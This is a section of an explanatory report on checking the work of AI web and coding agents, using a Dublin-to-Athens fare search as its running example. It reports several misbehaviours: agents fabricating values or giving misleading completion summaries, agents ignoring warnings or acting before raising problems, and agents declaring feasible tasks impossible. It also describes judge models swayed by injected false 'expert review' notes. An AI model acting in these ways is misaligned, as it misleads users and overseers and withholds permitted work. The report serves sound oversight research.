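Some judges have tools to open the files or query the database that the agent worked on. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues tested in November 2026 whether such judges trust what they find, using four models. They recorded each judge's normal verdict, then added a false note to its instructions saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion.

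This single note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task. In one case, the judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database correctly, then deferred to the expert and failed the run. In 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's, the judge had likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. Telling these models to investigate further would probably not help, because they gave in more often in runs where they had checked more.

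Brown and colleagues tried four remedies, and a one-line warning not to rely on earlier reviews worked best. It cut Sonnet's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut helpful reversals, where a note leads the judge to correct a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%.

The tasks involved databases, files, code and online research, but not operating a website. The notes also came from a supposed expert, not the agent under review, though they still had about half their effect when they appeared as one of the agent's own messages mid-run. According to *Gaming the Judge* (2026), judges that read the agent's reasoning can be swayed by it. It is therefore safer for a judge to examine the pages and commit to a verdict before seeing the completion report or anyone else's opinion.

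### Whether people notice errors

People miss many of the same errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a web agent that displays its plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed. In another task, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to a shopping cart, when the cart held two.

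The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%. Participants used the designs on different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but their explanations are consistent with it. Many who accepted a wrong answer said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

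For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list of requirements into a full interface, linked each item to the relevant screenshots, and compared this interface with the original display. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. Judging by the published averages, the gain came entirely from participants rejecting fewer correct answers. They accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. The new interface helped them find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the original.

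The check marks in the new interface may explain the misplaced confidence. They reflected the agent's own account, so participants saw a green tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. The interface made the agent's claims easier to read but added no independent evidence.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found similar overconfidence among programmers. Its 36 participants completed tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. The defective code passed the tests supplied with the task, but participants knew that these tests covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

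Time spent on a task was a better sign than confidence that a participant had fixed the defect. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. A visible failure also seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the programming tasks differed in difficulty.

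Everyday users may check less than the people in both studies, who were asked to check. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking an agent's work instead of reviewing it in full. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research showing that people take fluent writing and citations as signs of accuracy.

People check a result better when they have something short and independent to compare it with. In July 2025, Lee gave OpenAI's agent an image of a shopping list with 16 items marked (*ChatGPT Agent*, 2025). The agent copied 15 of them, leaving out the onions, and put all 15 in an online cart. Only a comparison with the original list would have revealed the omission, because the cart matched the agent's own list.

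### Reviewing the Dublin to Athens answer

Suppose the agent gives this answer: "The cheapest one-way flight on 30 December costs €240, via Frankfurt. Over the next two months, fares are lowest in the second half of January, at about €130." Both sentences address the request, and both fares look plausible.

Besides the message, the reviewer should ask for screenshots of the results page, the details of the chosen flight and the price graph. The browser software should save them automatically, with the step at which it took each one. A description written by the agent is no substitute. The reviewer, who may be a person or a judge model, can then work through the evidence in this order:

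1. Write down the request's seven conditions before reading the answer.
2. Read the answer only to see whether anything is missing. This takes a few seconds and can justify rejecting the answer, but not accepting it. Here, nothing is obviously missing.
3. Look at the last screenshot of the results page before the agent chose a flight. It should show the trip type, the number of passengers, both cities and the date. The agent also says that the flight is the cheapest, so the list should be in order of price. All of this is correct.
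4. Compare the flight's details with the answer. The departure date is 30 December, the fare is €240 for one adult, and no return flight is included.
5. Check the price graph's settings before its prices. The route is right and the dates run to the end of February, which covers either reading of "the next two months". But the software took this screenshot at step 6 of the run, and the agent didn't select "One way" until step 9. The €130 is a return fare.
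6. Before paying, look up the flight on the airline's own website. A different price there doesn't prove that the agent misread the page, because fares change. The saved screenshot settles what the agent saw, and the airline's page settles what the traveller will pay.

The reviewer checks the results page early because an error there would make the later checks pointless. The price graph needs its own check because the agent can open it with different settings from the final search. In this example, the reviewer can accept the flight and send the agent back for the price graph alone, explaining that the prices it reported were for return trips.

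## Getting the agent to say when it is unsure or has failed

In the review just described, someone had to work out from the order of two screenshots that €130 was a return fare. The agent could have made this unnecessary by reporting that it had read the price graph before selecting "One way". It may have said nothing because it never received a sign of trouble, because it didn't look for one, or because its training and instructions favoured finishing confidently.

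### Why the warning is missing

The first explanation fits the case where a site resets a date without showing an error message. If it is right, agents should report problems more often when the signs are obvious. This was true in the login experiment described earlier, where the agent usually reported the problem when the experimenter cut off its session.

Sometimes the agent doesn't check evidence that is within easy reach. The agent that accepted a false confirmation for an Amazon return could have opened the order in a step or two. Stronger models can do the same. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of problems from 886 sessions of everyday use inside the company. According to that account, Claude Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

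The third explanation starts with how developers score models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of being right would average 0.1 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists GPQA and SWE-bench among the widely cited tests that work this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) identifies only one evaluation on popular leaderboards, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal.

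Agent benchmarks create a similar incentive, which *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls compliance bias. WebArena scores the final state of a website, so an agent that spends extra steps on checking may reach the step limit and score zero. Some web-agent graders give the same zero to an agent that stops and to one that leaks the user's credit card details. Training on human ratings adds to the problem, because raters tend to prefer confident answers that complete the task.

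Agents have an incentive to guess, but that alone doesn't establish how much of their silence about doubt or failure it causes. Scoring can also reward giving no answer. On τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark that Advani used, an agent that only returned empty responses scored 38%, more than GPT-4o.

### When a tool returns nothing usable

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, September 2026) varied both the signs that a tool had failed and the instructions to the model. Its 1,024 questions each asked for an exact value from a fictional company system, such as an account balance or the status of a flight. The software forced the model to call a tool for the value, and the tool always returned something unusable. The response sometimes had the status "error", but more often it had the status "ok" and the value was missing, garbled or out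 of date.

If the balance comes back as "#Zx!!", an honest model reports that the service returned an unreadable value. A dishonest one invents a balance, gives "#Zx!!" as the balance, or makes a false excuse, such as claiming it has no access to balances. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled its answers. The main results cover the 688 questions that asked for something the tool was supposed to provide.

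The table gives the rates under a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the tool's value. The flight examples are invented.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers (%) | A similar fault on a flight site |
|---|---|---|
| An error or a timeout | 0 | The page fails to load |
| A blacked-out value | 45.3 | The site hides the fare until the user logs in |
| A garbled value | 23.3 | The fare contains stray symbols |
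| Outdated information or an unavailable value | 18.6 | The fare comes from an earlier search |
| No field for the value | 14.0 | The list shows times but no fares |
| An empty result | 8.1 | The price graph has no bars |
| A response cut off before the value | 3.5 | The list stops loading partway |

Overall, 14.1% of the answers were dishonest, nearly all of them fabrications. The model was completely honest when the tool reported an error. Web agents will often face failures that produce no error message, since a browser can load a page successfully whatever the page contains. But Sethi and colleagues used simulated tools, so their rates don't apply directly to browsing.

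The rate also varied with the instructions. It was 10.2% with no instruction about tool results. With the standard prompts of three agent frameworks (software kits for building agents), it ranged from 12.1% for smolagents to 24.7% for CrewAI, whose prompt has the most forceful instruction to give a final answer. Sethi and colleagues examined the prompts of nine frameworks, and none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails. The model could also give a value with a warning, but it did so only once in 5,111 responses.

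The best remedy was a short addition to the prompt. Before answering, the model had to write a line stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". This cut dishonest answers from 97 to 6 of the 688 (14.1% to 0.9%). An instruction to verify the result, with no set way to report failure, only reduced the rate to 6.5%. The status line probably works because the model has to report a status every time. The desktop agent that Kumar and colleagues tested could declare failure at any time but never did.

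The same addition helped less in the frameworks' own prompts. The rate fell from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents. It fell from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI on half of the subject areas. Almost half of the responses that left out the status line were fabrications, so software can treat a missing line as a warning.

Every tool result in the experiment was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" and gave up would have scored perfectly. A developer who adds the status line should also test it on requests where the tools work, to see how many good results the agent now rejects. Three other models from 2025 showed a similar pattern of dishonesty, but Sethi and colleagues tested the status line only on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

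They also suggest, but have not tested, turning silent failures into explicit ones before the model sees them. For the flight request, ordinary code could read the date on the results page and return an error if it isn't 30 December.

### What calibration measures

A status line allows only two answers. A developer can also ask the agent for the probability that it succeeded, but this helps only if the agent is reasonably well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches its actual success rate.

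Suppose an agent answers 100 flight requests. It states 90% confidence in 60 answers, and 45 of them are right. It states 60% confidence in the other 40, and 20 are right. The real success rates are therefore 75% and 50%. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and success, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = (60/100) × |0.90 − 0.75| + (40/100) × |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.13

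The developer can remove this error by treating "90%" as 75% and "60%" as 50%. But this doesn't make the agent better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and its AUROC stays at 0.63. An agent that stated 65% every time would also have an ECE of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5, so its confidence wouldn't help in choosing which answers to check.

### Overconfidence before, during and after a run

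*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) measured both properties on 100 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One agent wrote a fix for each task, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not run it. It made one estimate before the work began, three during the work and one after seeing the finished fix.

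| Measure | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate (%) | 35 | 22 | 27 |
| Average estimate a quarter of the way through (%) | 67 | 87 | 58 |
| Average estimate three-quarters of the way through (%) | 47 | 67 | 17 |
| Average estimate afterwards (%) | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC afterwards | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
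| AUROC afterwards, with the bug-finding prompt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident about finished work. Gemini's estimates before starting work averaged 99%, so they gave almost no information about which tasks were hard. Confidence fell during the runs, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. A developer who stopped a run whenever confidence dropped would lose successful runs along with failed ones.

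The estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards. This held for all three models, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer and draws attention away from the difficulty of the task.

With the bug-finding prompt, the reviewing agent had to look for problems before estimating the chance of success. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% because it noticed that another part of the program would leave out the new data. The fix failed. The bug-finding prompt gave the best calibration of the methods compared, lowering the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

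For GPT, the prompt lowered all the estimates by about the same amount. Rescaling the ordinary estimates with a formula worked better, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones. This effect is more useful, but it too could be due to chance.

These were coding tasks, and a flight's date is much easier to check than a change to a large program. Web research can still produce similar overconfidence, as it did with GPT-5 when a false article topped its search results. For the Dublin to Athens answer, a developer could ask a second model to find a reason the fare might be wrong, instead of asking whether it is right.

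### Reading confidence from the run

Another approach doesn't ask the agent for its opinion. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and a run leaves a long record of these probabilities. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, introduced in January 2026, summarises this record in 48 numbers of four kinds:

- how the model's confidence changes from one step to the next
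- how much it fluctuates within a step
- how confident the model is at the first and last steps
- the structure of the run, such as the number of steps and their length

A simple statistical model, logistic regression, then turns these numbers into an estimate:

C = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

C is the estimated chance of success, and x is the list of 48 numbers. The weights w and the constant b come from earlier runs whose outcomes are known. On most benchmarks, the confidence at the first or last step was the strongest single predictor, but no kind of feature was enough alone.

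The table compares the agent's stated confidence with a version of the method that keeps only the most useful features. SimpleQA contains factual questions, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and HLE contains very difficult questions from many fields.

| Benchmark | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, calibration method | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, calibration method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
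| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On HLE, the method's ECE was much better, but it hardly improved at identifying the few questions the agent got right. It probably learned that the agent rarely succeeds on these questions and lowered every estimate.

GAIA, whose tasks require planning and tools, is closer to web work. A version trained on seven other benchmarks had a better ECE on GAIA than one trained on GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142), but a worse AUROC (0.647 against 0.686). A version trained on multiple-choice questions transferred badly to HLE, with an ECE of 0.504. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't supply.

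Developers should compare any such score with a very simple baseline. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (August 2026) tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps, when a web agent is deciding whether to finish.

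### Noticing a problem and carrying on

Some agents proceed despite a warning sign. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tests for this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The two tasks in a pair are almost identical, but one contains a single problem that should make the agent stop, such as a missing detail, contradictory evidence or a broken tool. To pass that task, the agent has to refuse or ask for clarification before it takes any critical action. An agent that always acts or always refuses passes half of the tasks but never both in a pair.

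Across 17 models, agents correctly went ahead in 80.6% of the tasks where they should have, but correctly stopped in only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. The table shows what happened when agents should have stopped. Its first figure differs slightly from 59.1% because the 59.1% is an average over the kinds of problem.

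| Outcome | Share of runs (%) |
|---|---|
| The agent stopped and said so | 59.9 |
| It took no critical action, but did not say that it was stopping | 17.8 |
| It went ahead without objecting | 19.7 |
| It went ahead and also claimed to have held back | 2.6 |

In one pattern, which Liu and colleagues call half-acknowledgment, the agent mentions a restriction and then ignores it. GPT-5.4 read out the label "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected content. In another, the agent acts first and finds the problem later. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other, so the traveller had already lost the seat.

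When the problem emerged during the run, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned evidence of the problem, so missing information can't explain most of them. Agents did best when they lacked a necessary tool and worst when two sources conflicted. An agent searching for flights might therefore report that a page won't load but miss that the results and booking pages show different dates.

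Agents also need to work out what they are unsure about. An agent could be certain how to open the price graph but unsure what the user means by "analyse". In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent give separate scores at every step for its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about what the user wants. When the uncertainty score passes a threshold, the software makes the agent ask the user for clarification.

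Matsnev tested this prompt in June 2026 on five models, including GPT-5.1. Half of the tasks lacked important details. On simulated household tasks, the agents' F1 for asking at the right time was 73% higher with this prompt than with a single confidence score. In a simulated shop, the prompt worked better than the alternatives with every model.

### Training, and what current models do

Prompts work against whatever the model has learned, so some researchers change the score used in training. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state a confidence with each answer and rewards it like this:

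R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%. Ordinary scoring would give both zero. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, it scores −0.27 on average by stating 90% and 0.09 by stating 30%. The model therefore scores higher by answering correctly and by stating its actual chance of being right.

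Developers report some encouraging figures for current models, though mostly from outside web browsing. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's rates of dishonest summaries after failed coding sessions, which were 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. A low rate on one such test is not conclusive, however. In almost half of its failed steps in the coding study *Multi-step SWE*, the newer Fable 5.1 did not mention the gaps.

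A model that reports its completed work more accurately isn't necessarily more willing to say "I don't know". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model. It reports that in an automated audit, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had completed a task. But when it answered factual questions from memory, it declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. It was also more willing to follow instructions to state something false when it judged the harm to be low.

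OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers browsing and professional computer use, and reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions. This result concerns the agent's actions, and an agent that avoids destructive ones can still report the wrong fare.

### Giving up too easily

An agent can also declare failure on tasks it could have completed. In the original WebArena experiments in 2023, GPT-4 received a hint that it could declare a task impossible, and it did so for 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Without the hint, its overall success rate rose from 11.7% to 14.4%, but the share of impossible tasks it recognised fell from 77.8% to 44.4%. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but developers who add a status line or a "stop if unsure" instruction will probably face a similar trade-off.

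Checks outside the model can also interfere with legitimate work. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested software that pauses an agent before an action if a required detail, a confirmation or the user's permission is missing, then tells the user what is missing. In 144 scenarios with seven families of models, it blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, but on authorised tasks the agents remained usable in 75% to 92% of cases.

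It can be hard to choose between boldness and caution. In Liu and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same score for complete pairs, but Gemini went ahead correctly in 90.5% of cases and stopped correctly in 65.4%, while the figures for Opus were 76.5% and 79.0%.

Suppose 10 of every 100 requests contain a problem that should stop the agent. At these rates, Opus would fail to carry out about 13 more of the 90 good requests than Gemini and wrongly go ahead with 1.4 fewer of the 10 bad ones. Opus would be the better choice only if wrongly going ahead did more than nine times as much harm as failing to carry out a good request. If half of the requests contained a problem, Opus would be better even if wrongly going ahead did only slightly more harm.

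### Choosing a threshold

The same reasoning applies to a single answer. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, W the cost of a wrong answer and N the cost of no answer. A right answer costs nothing. Giving the answer has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, so the agent should give it when:

p > 1 − N / W

In the invented examples below, no answer costs the traveller €5 worth of time, because they have to search for the flight themselves.

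| Use of the fare | Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller sees the price again before paying | €10 | 50% |
| Colleagues plan a trip around it | €25 | 80% |
| The agent buys a non-refundable ticket | €250 | 98% |

An agent with one fixed confidence threshold will therefore be too cautious for some requests and too bold for others. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that tests state the threshold in their instructions and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 90%, for example, a wrong answer would lose nine points, a right answer would gain one, and "I don't know" would score zero.

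A warning gives the agent a third option. Suppose checking a doubtful fare takes the traveller time worth €2, and the traveller searches again only if the fare is wrong. In the first example, the agent should then give the fare without a warning above 60% confidence, with a warning between 40% and 60%, and not at all below 40%.

These thresholds work only if the confidence is accurate. The agent in the calibration example stated 90% confidence in 60 answers, so it would pass the 80% threshold every time. Its 15 wrong answers would cost €375, whereas answering none of the 60 requests would cost €300. If the developer had corrected "90%" to 75%, the agent would have held back all 60 answers or added a warning to them.

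High thresholds are hard to verify. To be reasonably sure that an agent is right at least 98% of the time, a developer needs about 150 similar test runs with no failures. Few developers will have that many for one kind of booking, so for a non-refundable ticket it is simpler to have the agent show the traveller the date, trip type and fare, and wait for approval before it pays.
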